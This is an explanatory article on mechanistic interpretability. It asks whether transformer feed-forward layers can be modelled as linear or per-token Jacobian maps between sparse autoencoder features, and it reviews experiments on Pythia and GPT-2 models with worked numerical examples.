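# Modelling transformer feed-forward layers as linear maps between sparse autoencoder features

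## The feed-forward layer, its features and the map between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the feed-forward layer has been especially hard to explain. This layer, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, sits next to an attention layer in every block of the network. One proposal is to rewrite the MLP layer's input and output as short lists of interpretable features, then look for a single matrix of weights that predicts the output features from the input features. If such a matrix works, each output feature can be described as a weighted sum of input features, with positive or negative weights.

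### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token, and every layer adds its output to the stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while an MLP layer works on each token separately.

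The MLP layer usually takes in the residual stream after attention has added its output. Much of the evidence on feature-to-feature maps comes from Pythia, a family of small open models that runs the two layers in parallel. Pythia's MLP layer therefore takes in the stream as it was before that block's attention (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

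Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write the layer as

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into a longer vector, σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ returns the result to the original length. The constants b₁ and b₂ are biases. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Pythia-410M has a stream of 1,024 dimensions, so at that ratio each layer has 4,096 neurons.

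Only σ is nonlinear. Without it, the whole layer would reduce to a single matrix, W₂W₁. The simplest common choice for σ is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Pythia uses GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is a smoothed ReLU. It maps 3 to about 2.996, 1 to about 0.84, and −1 to about −0.16, where ReLU would give zero. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but GELU is curved everywhere, so no neuron in a Pythia model is exactly linear over any range. Farnik and colleagues note that most recent language models instead use gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of hidden values together. The equation above does not cover those layers.

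### From neurons to features

Neurons are poor units for describing the layer because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This can work because any one concept is absent from most text, so few directions are in use at once and they seldom interfere. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better as units, because one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

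A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for finding such directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

s = τ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Ds + d

The vector s has many more entries than x, and the expansion factor is the ratio of their lengths. The function τ sets most entries of s to zero. Each entry of s is a feature, its value on a token is the feature's activation, and the corresponding column of D is the feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the few active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's activation, plus a constant.

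Training adjusts the matrices and biases to keep the reconstruction error small, which is the mean squared difference between x and x̂. When τ is ReLU, something more has to keep the features few. The natural quantity to limit is L0, the number of non-zero entries in s, but L0 changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use an L1 penalty in its place, a cost proportional to the sum of absolute activations, and minimise

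‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|sᵢ|

The penalty shrinks feature activations. If a feature's best activation is 2 and α is 0.5, minimising (2 − s)² + 0.5|s| gives s = 1.75. A best activation of 10 would shrink to 9.75. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that activations from an L1-trained SAE therefore systematically understate how strongly a feature is present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) sets τ to TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. This fixes L0 at k, so the loss needs no penalty and contains only reconstruction error. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) instead uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. These choices also affect any map between two SAEs, because if only one SAE shrinks its activations, the map's weights have to compensate.

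Some of the evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons comes from automated scoring. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, had a language model describe a feature from passages where it was active, then use the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. SAE features scored higher than the raw coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth. Independent component analysis matched the SAE by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE brought minimal improvement.

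Dunefsky and colleagues also examined by hand 50 random features of an SAE trained on MLP inputs at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and judged 38 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 4 not. Understanding a connection in a map between features requires both the input and output features to be interpretable. If output features were interpretable at the same rate, and independently of the input features, only about 58% of pairs would meet this requirement.

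### The connection matrix

With one SAE before the MLP layer and another after it, every token has a list of input features, u, and a list of output features, v. The proposal is that a fixed matrix W, the same for every token, gives

v ≈ Wu

W has one row per output feature and one column per input feature. Row i holds the weights for computing output feature i. On a given token, input feature j contributes Wᵢⱼuⱼ to that output feature.

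Farnik and colleagues give typical figures of 1,000 for the model's width and 32 for the expansion factor, which makes about 32,000 features on each side and roughly a billion weights in the matrix W. An MLP layer of that width with the usual 4,000 neurons has about 8 million weights in its two matrices, so W is about 128 times larger than the layer it is meant to explain. W helps a reader only if most of its entries are zero. Farnik and colleagues compare a Python function with five arguments to one with 32,000; nobody could reason about the second, however clearly its arguments were named. On any single token, though, only 32 columns of W are used if the SAE has k = 32.

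Given the two SAEs, one can write down exactly the function that W approximates. Decode the input features into a stream vector, run the MLP layer on it, and encode the result. With primes for the output SAE:

v = τ′(E′[W₂ σ(W₁(Du + d) + b₁) + b₂] + e′)

Neighbouring linear steps merge, and the formula shortens to

v = τ′(B σ(Au + a) + b)

where A = W₁D and B = E′W₂, and the vectors a and b collect the constants. Two nonlinear steps remain, the layer's own σ and the output SAE's τ′. If neither of them did anything, W would be the product BA (up to a constant), and anyone could compute it from the weights without running the model on a single sentence. Because they do matter, researchers fit W to recorded activations.

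The formula also differs from the real layer in that it starts from the reconstruction Du + d, while the real layer acts on x itself. Whatever the input SAE fails to reconstruct still affects the real output. Two tokens can therefore have identical input features but different output features, and no function of u, linear or otherwise, can fit both.

### Three meanings of "linear"

The claim that an MLP layer is linear can mean that it is linear in the raw activation x. In that case, some matrix M gives MLP(x) ≈ Mx for all inputs, perhaps with a constant added. This is false in general because σ is nonlinear, but it could hold roughly if most neurons stayed in the range where GELU is nearly linear.

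The claim v ≈ Wu is different because the encoder has a threshold, so u is not a linear function of x. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the bias in a ReLU encoder keeps a feature at zero until x reaches far enough along the feature's direction, and that past that point the activation measures the distance from the threshold rather than from zero.

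For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the SAE has two features, u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1). Suppose also that an output feature is v = 2u₁ + u₂, which is linear in the SAE features.

| x | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| (4, 2) | (3, 1) | 7 |

Doubling x from (2, 1) to (4, 2) raises v from 2 to 7, not to 4, so v is not linear in x. Nor is it linear plus a constant, since raising x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves v unchanged and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 2. But v is exactly linear in u, rising by 2 for each unit of u₁ and by 1 for each unit of u₂.

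The same example can be written as an MLP layer, which computes exactly this v when W₁ is the identity matrix, both entries of b₁ are −1, σ is ReLU and W₂ = (2, 1). So a layer can be nonlinear in x and still reduce to a connection matrix without any error, provided that the input SAE has the same thresholds as the neurons. Real layers are not guaranteed to reduce this way. For example, if each feature is either 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) is active only when both features are present. A matrix that is correct when only one feature is present must give each feature a weight of zero, so it predicts 0 when both are present, although the true value is 1. Whether W can replace a layer depends on how much of the layer's computation resembles the first example rather than the second.

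"Linear" can also mean linear around one input. For a given token, the Jacobian is the table of slopes that describe how much each output feature changes when one input feature changes slightly. Every smooth function has a Jacobian at every input, so its existence is little evidence that the map is linear. Its usefulness depends on how far from the input the slopes stay accurate and how much they change from one token to the next. The slope of a single GELU neuron, for example, is close to zero at z = −3, 0.5 at z = 0 and about 1.01 at z = 3.

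Dunefsky and colleagues show why evidence from a single input is limited, using an output feature that depends on an input feature for Polish surnames in one text. It is impossible to tell from that text alone whether English surnames would activate the output feature elsewhere, or whether Polish surnames always do. They call a connection that holds for all inputs input-invariant. The weights of W are input-invariant by design, which makes them attractive but also means they can be wrong on any particular token.

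### Scoring the map

Researchers can fit W in much the same way as an SAE, by minimising the mean squared difference between v and Wu over many tokens, with an L1 penalty on the weights if they want a sparse matrix. The sparsity of W is separate from the sparsity of the SAE's activations. Even if an SAE has only 32 active features per token, W can have thousands of non-zero weights in every row, because different tokens use different columns.

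Reconstruction error also depends on scale. If one feature's activations are ten times larger than another's, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much squared error, so a few features with very large activations can dominate an average over thousands.

Even if W has a low error on the features, the language model may work badly with W in place of the layer. Researchers check this with cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity, the exponential of the loss, of 4. Dunefsky and colleagues measure how much a model's loss on a large body of text increases when they swap in a replacement for the MLP layer. Models depend on some layers more than others, so when Farnik and colleagues test an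 SAE, they divide the increase in loss by the increase that results from setting the same activations to zero. Testing a connection matrix this way requires encoding the input, multiplying by W and decoding the result, so some of the increase in loss comes from the two SAEs.

### Where the views divide

One view, suggested by a 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M, is that most output features of an MLP layer are close to weighted sums of input features, with a small group of exceptions. Another is that the layer is nearly linear only around each input, so its Jacobian, recomputed for every token, describes it better than any fixed matrix. A third is that a replacement for the layer needs a nonlinear part, such as the sparse hidden layer of a transcoder, a wide network that learns to reproduce the MLP layer's output from its input. Much of the disagreement is about method. One question is whether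 W is faithful once it predicts the output features, or only if the language model still predicts text with W in the layer's place. Another is how hard training should push the weights towards zero, since a sparser matrix is easier to read but fits worse. It is also disputed whether one can infer from the sign and size of a weight how the layer computes an output feature, or only which features tend to occur together.

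## The view that most output features are weighted sums of input features

The case for one fixed matrix comes mainly from a small experiment, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* (Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman, December 2023). Riggs and colleagues took SAEs trained on either side of the MLP layer in Pythia-70M-deduped and looked for the simplest function that would predict the output features from the input features. For most features, in most of the layers they tried, a matrix did almost as well as a small neural network. They had not expected a matrix to be enough, writing that an MLP's computation "surely can't be all linear".

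### Four functions compared

Riggs and colleagues trained four functions for each of layers 1 to 5. They minimised squared error alone, with no penalty on the weights.

| Function | Hidden layer | Final ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | no | no |
| ReLU(Wu) | no | yes |
| Q ReLU(Pu) | yes | no |
| ReLU(Q ReLU(Pu)) | yes | yes |

Here W, P and Q are newly trained matrices, not the layer's own weights. Adding a bias did not improve the loss, so Riggs and colleagues left it out.

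In all five layers, the two functions with a hidden layer ended at about the same loss. The two without one also ended close to each other, at a higher loss. The last function in the table has the same form as the exact function from u to v, with ReLU in place of GELU. Removing its outer ReLU, which corresponds to the output SAE's threshold, barely changed the loss, but removing its hidden layer, which corresponds to the neurons, raised it. Most of W's error therefore seems to come from the neurons.

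A hidden layer helps because it can respond to combinations of features, even without a bias. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are each 0 or 1, then u₁ − ReLU(u₁ − u₂) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. So the functions compared with W could have used such combinations wherever the data contained them.

### The gap for each feature

Riggs and colleagues kept the simpler function from each group, the matrix W and the fitted MLP Q ReLU(Pu). The fitted MLP had the lower loss on average, and its advantage was largest in layers 2 and 5. This difference could come from a few features that W predicts much worse, even if it predicts most features about as well. To check, they subtracted each output feature's loss under the fitted MLP from its loss under W and normalised the difference by the size of the layer's activations.

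The last step corrects for differences in scale between layers. The norm (length) of the MLP activations is 13 in layer 4 and 52 in layer 5. This fourfold difference is enough to explain why layer 5's training loss, 0.059, is about sixteen times layer 4's, 0.0038.

Riggs and colleagues counted a feature as linear if its gap was below 0.001, a threshold they called "sort of arbitrary".

| Layer | Features with a gap below 0.001 | Five largest gaps | Typical outlier features among the five |
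|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.1401, 0.0860, 0.0159, 0.0150, 0.0125 | 2 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.3370, 0.3324, 0.2910, 0.1682, 0.1069 | 4 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.0456, 0.0163, 0.0122, 0.0101, 0.0069 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0529, 0.0134, 0.0106, 0.0106, 0.0099 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.5555, 0.0116, 0.0052, 0.0040, 0.0038 | none |

A small gap means that a hidden layer adds little for that feature. W may still predict the feature poorly, because the gap is also small when neither function can predict it.

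Layer 5 has the highest share of linear features, but it is also one of the two layers where the fitted MLP has the largest average advantage, because of a single feature. That feature's gap of 1.5555 is 134 times the next largest and adds as much to the layer's total as about 1,555 features exactly at the threshold would, but it counts as only one feature in the percentage.

Layer 2 shows a milder version of the same pattern, with five features whose gaps exceed 0.1. In layer 1, the nonlinearity is spread across more features. Its largest gaps are smaller than layer 2's, but 22% of its features are over the threshold, meaning they gained from a hidden layer. "Linear with a few exceptions" is therefore a fair description of layers 2 to 5 but a poor one of layer 1.

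### Outlier features

Many of the worst cases are outlier features, which Riggs and colleagues describe as having very high activations on the first couple of tokens of a text and on its first delimiter, such as a full stop or a line break. In layers 1 to 4, outlier features make up ten of the twenty features in the table and more than half of the summed gap in every row, reaching 84% in layer 1. The five worst features in layer 5 also have very high activations, but the first does not look like a typical outlier feature and the other four respond mostly to odd tokens.

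It is less clear that the layer computes outlier features more nonlinearly than other features. The normalisation is by layer, not by feature, so a feature with very large activations can have a large gap even if its relative error is ordinary. Riggs and colleagues attribute the outlier features' high loss to their high activations.

The weights of the fitted MLP are slightly better evidence. In layer 4, the feature with the largest gap had weights above 0.1 from 112 hidden units, while the median feature had 9 such weights. But a large output also needs large weights, so scale may explain part of this difference too. Dividing each feature's gap by its variance would help separate the two explanations.

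If outlier features are the main exceptions, W is still useful for the rest. Riggs and colleagues thought that outlier features help a model predict text but are of little use for steering it. They then trained a sparse W on the linear features alone, which gave short weighted sums that a person can read.

They described this as quick work with many arbitrary choices. They also called it correlational, because W reproduces how u and v vary together and they had not yet tested whether changing an input feature changes the output feature. The same procedure also made many attention features look linear, which is odd because attention layers bring in information from other tokens.

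### Why sparse features favour a linear map

A matrix can model the feed-forward layer's map between features well even though GELU is curved everywhere. This is partly because a straight line can pass through any two points. If a feature is always either off or on at the same level, any function of that feature alone takes only two values, so a straight line fits it exactly.

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2u − 4), where u is always 0 or 5. Its output is 0 when the feature is off and 6 when it is on. A weight of 1.2 gives both values exactly, even though the neuron is nonlinear. At other levels of u the same weight is wrong:

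| u | ReLU(2u − 4) | 1.2u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 9.6 |

GELU behaves in the same way. Suppose a neuron's input is −3 when a feature is off and 3 when the feature is on with an activation of 6. Turning the feature on raises the neuron's output by 3, so the right weight is 3/6 = 0.5. This is GELU's average slope between −3 and 3, which differs from its slope at either point.

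SAE features come closer to this ideal than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, because they are exactly zero on most tokens. But their activations vary when they are nonzero, and no one has tested how much W's success depends on those activations staying within a narrow range.

The argument also leaves out features that occur together. If two features never appear on the same token, as with features for two different words, W can give each its own weight and be exact for both. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues studied statistical relationships between features in adjacent layers, with attention included. They found that many features pass through from the layer before and that some are close to boolean combinations of earlier features. A weighted sum can exactly express "A or B" if A and B never occur together, but it cannot express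 "A and B".

The error an "and" causes depends on how often the two features occur together. Let v be 1 when u₁ and u₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, they occur together on only 0.01% of tokens. The best weights are then about 0.01 each, so W predicts 0.02 when v is 1. W misses the output feature almost completely, but its mean squared error is only about 0.0001 because v is 1 on so few tokens.

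Now suppose that u₁ alone, u₂ alone and the pair together each account for 1% of tokens. The best weights are then 1/3 each, so W predicts 1/3 for either feature alone and 2/3 for the pair. W models the output feature much better than in the first case, but its mean squared error is higher, at about 0.0033. On this scale, the first case would pass a threshold of 0.001 and the second would fail it.

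Such combinations may be common in total even if each one is rare. Riggs and colleagues assume roughly 20 active features per token, which makes 190 pairs.

The neurons also help explain the near-linearity. Balogh (2026) points out in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that GELU is close to a straight line over most of its range, since GELU(z) is roughly z above 1 and roughly 0 below −3. A neuron whose input stays well above 1 on every token is nearly linear, and one whose input stays below −3 contributes almost nothing. A neuron that moves between the two ranges is not linear in its input, but it can still be linear in the SAE features if its range is determined by a single feature that has about the same value whenever it is active.

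Balogh also argues that the small nonlinear terms of thousands of neurons average out. The linear part that would remain has an exact formula, which Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, make it possible to compute for normally distributed inputs. Write z = W₁x + b₁ for the inputs to the neurons. They use Stein's lemma, which applies to jointly normal variables:

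Cov(σ(zᵢ), xⱼ) = E[σ′(zᵢ)] · Cov(zᵢ, xⱼ)

The quantity E[σ′(zᵢ)] is the average slope of neuron i over all inputs. Putting this into the standard formula for a least-squares fit gives

MLP(x) ≈ W₂SW₁x + c

where S is a diagonal matrix of the average slopes and c is a constant. In the best linear approximation, then, each neuron simply multiplies its input by its average slope.

For a GELU neuron whose input is a standard normal variable, the average slope is 0.5, and the best straight line explains about 72% of the variance in its output. If many such neurons have independent inputs, averaging their outputs shrinks the linear and nonlinear parts at the same rate, so a linear map still explains about 72% of the variance.

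When neurons with weakly correlated inputs are added together, the curved parts of their outputs cancel faster than the straight parts. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.1, the straight parts of the outputs also correlate at 0.1, but the curved parts correlate at only about 0.01. In a sum of 1,000 such neurons with equal weights, a linear map explains about 96% of the variance. A layer can therefore be much more linear than its individual neurons. This cancellation is weaker for an output feature that depends on only a few neurons, or on neurons with strongly correlated inputs.

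SAE features are far from normally distributed, so this formula describes a map on raw activations better than it describes W. Belrose and Rigg also tested their method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, not on a transformer. That network became less linear during training. The variance that the linear approximation left unexplained began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while a quadratic approximation still explained more than 95% of the variance at the end of training. The linear approximation still identified parts of the input that mattered, since removing its four most important directions from the images brought the network's accuracy below 50%.

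### Later tests and larger models

No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison by Riggs and colleagues on a larger model. The closest later test using SAE features is by Farnik and colleagues, on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They varied one input feature at a time, held the others fixed, and measured the effect on one output feature. Of the 10,000 relationships they sampled, 88% were linear. This supports a weaker claim than the one about W, because the slope can differ from token to token. They had also trained their SAEs to make the Jacobian sparse, and found more linear relationships with these than with ordinary SAEs.

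Balogh tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using raw activations rather than SAE features. Balogh replaced one MLP layer at a time with a matrix and a constant fitted to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then measured the change in perplexity. If a layer is nearly linear in x, its output features should also be close to weighted sums of its input features. The remaining differences would come from the input SAE's reconstruction error and the output SAE's threshold, and the threshold made little difference in Pythia-70M. A small increase in perplexity would therefore support W indirectly.

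| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 23 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 5 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 6 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 6 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
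| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

GPT-2 Large is the best case for the linear view, since replacing any one of its 36 MLP layers with a matrix raises perplexity by 3.7% or less. The results are less favourable for the Pythia models, the family in which Riggs and colleagues found their high percentages. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4%, but replacing layer 0 makes it about six times higher. Riggs and colleagues did not report on layer 0 of Pythia-70M.

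Balogh suggests that the two families differ because Pythia's MLP layers, unlike GPT-2's, don't receive the output of their own block's attention. This is a conjecture, as the families also encode word positions differently. A small rise in perplexity can mean either that a layer is nearly linear or that it contributes little to the prediction.

In Balogh's data, a few tokens also account for most of the increase in loss. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the matrix raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Balogh tried to predict these increases from 13 properties of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and position in the text. In the three layers tested, the properties explained at most 1.3% of the variance. The exceptions in GPT-2 Medium therefore can't be described as simply as those in Pythia-70M, where the first tokens and first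 delimiter activate the outlier features.

Errors also build up when matrices replace several layers at once. Balogh reports that replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 in GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%. Four increases of 2.5% would compound to about 10%, but replacing layers 10 to 13 together raised perplexity by 17.9%. However, Balogh measured the single-layer and four-layer results on different stretches of text. After further training, the model with four fixed matrices ended 13.5% below its original perplexity. Ordinary fine-tuning of the unmodified model lowered perplexity more, by 14.8%, so the improvement is not evidence that removing the nonlinearity helped.

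## The view that the layer is linear only around each input

A neuron that is fully on for one token can be off for the next, so a fixed matrix can only be a compromise between the two. The alternative is to use each token's own Jacobian, which is computed directly from the model's weights rather than fitted to data.

### Tracing one feature back through the layer

MLP linearisation, a method from early 2024, applies this idea to one output feature at a time. Before the threshold, output feature i has the score eᵢ · MLP(x), where eᵢ is the feature's row in the output encoder E′. At a particular input, the gradient of this score is

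n = W₁ᵀ diag(σ′(z)) W₂ᵀ eᵢ

where z = W₁x + b₁ holds the inputs to the neurons and σ′(z) holds their slopes. Read from right to left, W₂ᵀ turns the feature's direction into a weight for each neuron, the slopes scale those weights by how responsive each neuron is at this input, and W₁ᵀ turns the result into a direction in the residual stream. If x changes by a small amount Δx, the score changes by about n · Δx.

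Because the residual stream is a sum, n also splits the score into contributions from the token's embedding and from each earlier layer. Multiplying n by every token's embedding ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token should activate the feature, which takes one gradient instead of some 48,000 runs of the model.

The method's developers tried it on five features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, small language models with one and two layers. (The GELU-1L features come from an SAE on the neurons themselves, so W₂ drops out of the formula.) One GELU-1L feature appeared to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in Python code, but the ranking also gave a high score to a Hindi letter. When the developers ran the model on that letter, the feature did activate, though less strongly, so slopes from one text had correctly predicted the feature's behaviour on a very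 different one.

The method failed on a feature for "'t", as in "doesn't". Based on the slopes, attention to earlier words contributed only 0.34 to the feature's score in one text. But swapping in the attention output from a text where the feature was inactive changed its activation by 1.12. A swap is a large change that can switch neurons on or off.

The developers also used the same feature for a simple check of linearity. They calculated the vector n on a text that strongly activated the feature, then added it to the stream in five other short texts. If the layer were linear, the score would rise by the same amount each time.

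| Last word of the text | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 |

The rise for "dont" is more than twice the rise for "testing". Some of the difference may come from LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before it enters the MLP layer, but the slopes work best on texts that already activate the feature.

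A GELU-2L feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary behaved similarly. The developers computed its gradient on 48 texts and compared the gradients' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 texts with the highest scores, 0.31 among the 24 with the lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. So the gradient had roughly one direction when the feature was active, and that direction was almost useless for the other texts.

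The developers also hoped to express this feature in terms of a few features of the previous MLP layer. However, 512 of the 16,384 features had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution would give a similar number, so the developers could not use the slopes to pick out a short list.

### The Jacobian between features

Farnik and colleagues calculate the slopes between all active input features and all active output features at once. Their formula follows from tracking a small rise δ in input feature j on one token:

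1. The input decoder adds δ times column j of D to the stream vector.
2. W₁ turns this into a change in the input of every neuron, equal to δ times column j of W₁D.
3. Each neuron multiplies the change in its input by its slope, σ′(z).
4. W₂ combines the neurons' changes into a change in the layer's output.
5. Row i of the output encoder E′ turns this into a change in output feature i.

Dividing by δ gives the slope for one pair of features, using A = W₁D and B = E′W₂ as before:

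Jᵢⱼ = Σₗ Bᵢₗ σ′(zₗ) Aₗⱼ

The sum runs over the neurons. For all active pairs together, the formula is

J = E′(active) · W₂ · diag(σ′(z)) · W₁ · D(active)

where E′(active) contains only the rows for active output features and D(active) only the columns for active input features.

Inactive features have zero slopes because both SAEs use TopK. An inactive output feature stays at zero after a small enough change, so its slopes are zero. Raising an inactive input feature would leave more than k features active, which the SAE never produces, so Farnik and colleagues set those slopes to zero as well. Their SAEs for Pythia-410M have 65,536 features each, giving about 4.3 billion input-output pairs. With k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs have a non-zero slope on any token. Calculating J therefore takes little enough compute to do during training, and Farnik and colleagues train their Jacobian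 SAEs with a penalty on its entries.

The weights are the same for every token, so only σ′(z) and the choice of active features differ. Changes in σ′(z) can alter both the size and the sign of the connection between two features. Suppose two neurons connect a pair of features, with products BᵢₗAₗⱼ of 1 and −0.6. If both neurons have an input of 3, where GELU's slope is about 1.01, the connection has a slope of about 0.40. If the second neuron's input drops to −3, the connection's slope rises to 1.02. If the first neuron's input is −3 and the second's is 3, the connection's slope is −0.62.

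### Changing one feature at a time

Farnik and colleagues varied one active input feature at a time. Because a slope of zero does not rule out a large effect from a large change, they varied the feature from zero up to 5 or one unit above its actual activation, whichever was higher. The median activation was 2.5.

Linear relationships made up 88% of the sample. Another 10% stayed at zero up to some point, then jumped and continued as a straight line. The remaining 2% fitted neither description, but most of these curved only gently. Farnik and colleagues don't name the model for this sample, though the figures beside it are from layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

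One test in layer 15 of Pythia-410M lowered an input feature by 1 and compared the size of the resulting change in an output feature with the size of the slope. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs. Lowering a feature by 1 is a demanding test when its typical activation is 2.5, but many of the pairs were easy to predict. In one set of Jacobian SAEs for this layer, the median feature pair has an average absolute slope of only about 0.0007, so predicting no change would also have been nearly right. A success rate for pairs with large slopes would be more informative.

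Most of the failures formed a cluster in which the slope was near zero but the output feature changed a lot. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, this cluster contained 2.1% of pairs, and failures scattered elsewhere made up another 0.4%. The cluster was caused by the jump to zero when TopK drops a feature. Suppose an output feature has a value of 2.01, needs at least 2.00 to be among the 32 largest, and has a slope of 0.02. Lowering the input feature by 1 brings the value to 1.99. The output feature then drops out of the top 32 and becomes zero, a change of 2.01 instead of 0.02. Because TopK is part of the SAE, the MLP layer itself may have been perfectly linear over this range.

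### Linear in each feature but not in both

The experiments changed only one input feature at a time, so these results do not show that v is a weighted sum of the input features. Consider an output feature that is the product of two input features, v = ab. If b stays at 3, then v = 3a, a straight line whose slope predicts the effect of any change in a. The same is true of b when a stays fixed. A product therefore passes both of Farnik's tests perfectly, but no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

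| a | b | v = ab | Slope for a | Slope for b | Best fixed weights, 1.11a + 1.11b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6.7 |

The weight for a would have to be 1 when b is 1 and 3 when b is 3. Adding a constant helps, but the best such fit, 2a + 2b − 4, is still off by 1 for every value in the table.

An ordinary MLP layer can approximate a product with only four neurons. When a and b are small, GELU(a + b) + GELU(−a − b) − GELU(a − b) − GELU(b − a) is about 3.2ab.

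Changing two features together would expose the problem. When a = b = 3, lowering either feature by 1 reduces v by 3, so a weighted sum would fall by 6 if both were lowered. But v, the product ab, falls by only 5, from 9 to 4.

The product also shows that multiplying each slope by its feature's activation does not always give a valid breakdown of the output. At a = b = 3, each feature contributes 9, so the total is 18, twice the true value. Integrated gradients avoid this double counting by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline, such as all features at zero, to the actual input. With the zero baseline, the average slope for each feature is 1.5, so each contributes 4.5 and the total is 9.

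In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to test whether Jacobian SAEs reduce the number of connections a model needs. They used a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They ranked the connections between features, kept only the strongest, and measured how much the model's predictions changed as they cut more. They computed each output feature by running the real MLP layer with every unconnected input feature set to zero, so the test did not assume linearity.

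Summed over all layers, Jacobian SAEs did 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They did 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers, but 14.1% worse in the last layer and much worse in the first. Fillingham and colleagues attribute the first-layer result to poor tuning, and it hardly affected the total. Training for small slopes therefore made connections only slightly easier to remove in this model.

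### How much the slopes vary

If v were a weighted sum of the input features, the slope for a given pair would be the same on every token where both features are active. Farnik and colleagues didn't test this directly, but their published summary statistics allow a rough test. For each pair of features, they recorded the slope's average absolute value and its standard deviation across tokens. The table below compares the medians of these two quantities over all pairs, and then their means.

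| Model and layer | Median number of tokens per pair | Median absolute slope | Median standard deviation | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3 | 0.00867 | 0.00220 | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 2 | 0.00446 | 0.00112 | 25% | 29% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 6 | 0.000676 | 0.000258 | 38% | 46% |

The typical slope therefore varies by roughly a quarter to a half of its size. In the product example, each slope is 1 on half the tokens and 3 on the other half, which gives a ratio of 50%. The ratio for Pythia-410M is not far below that.

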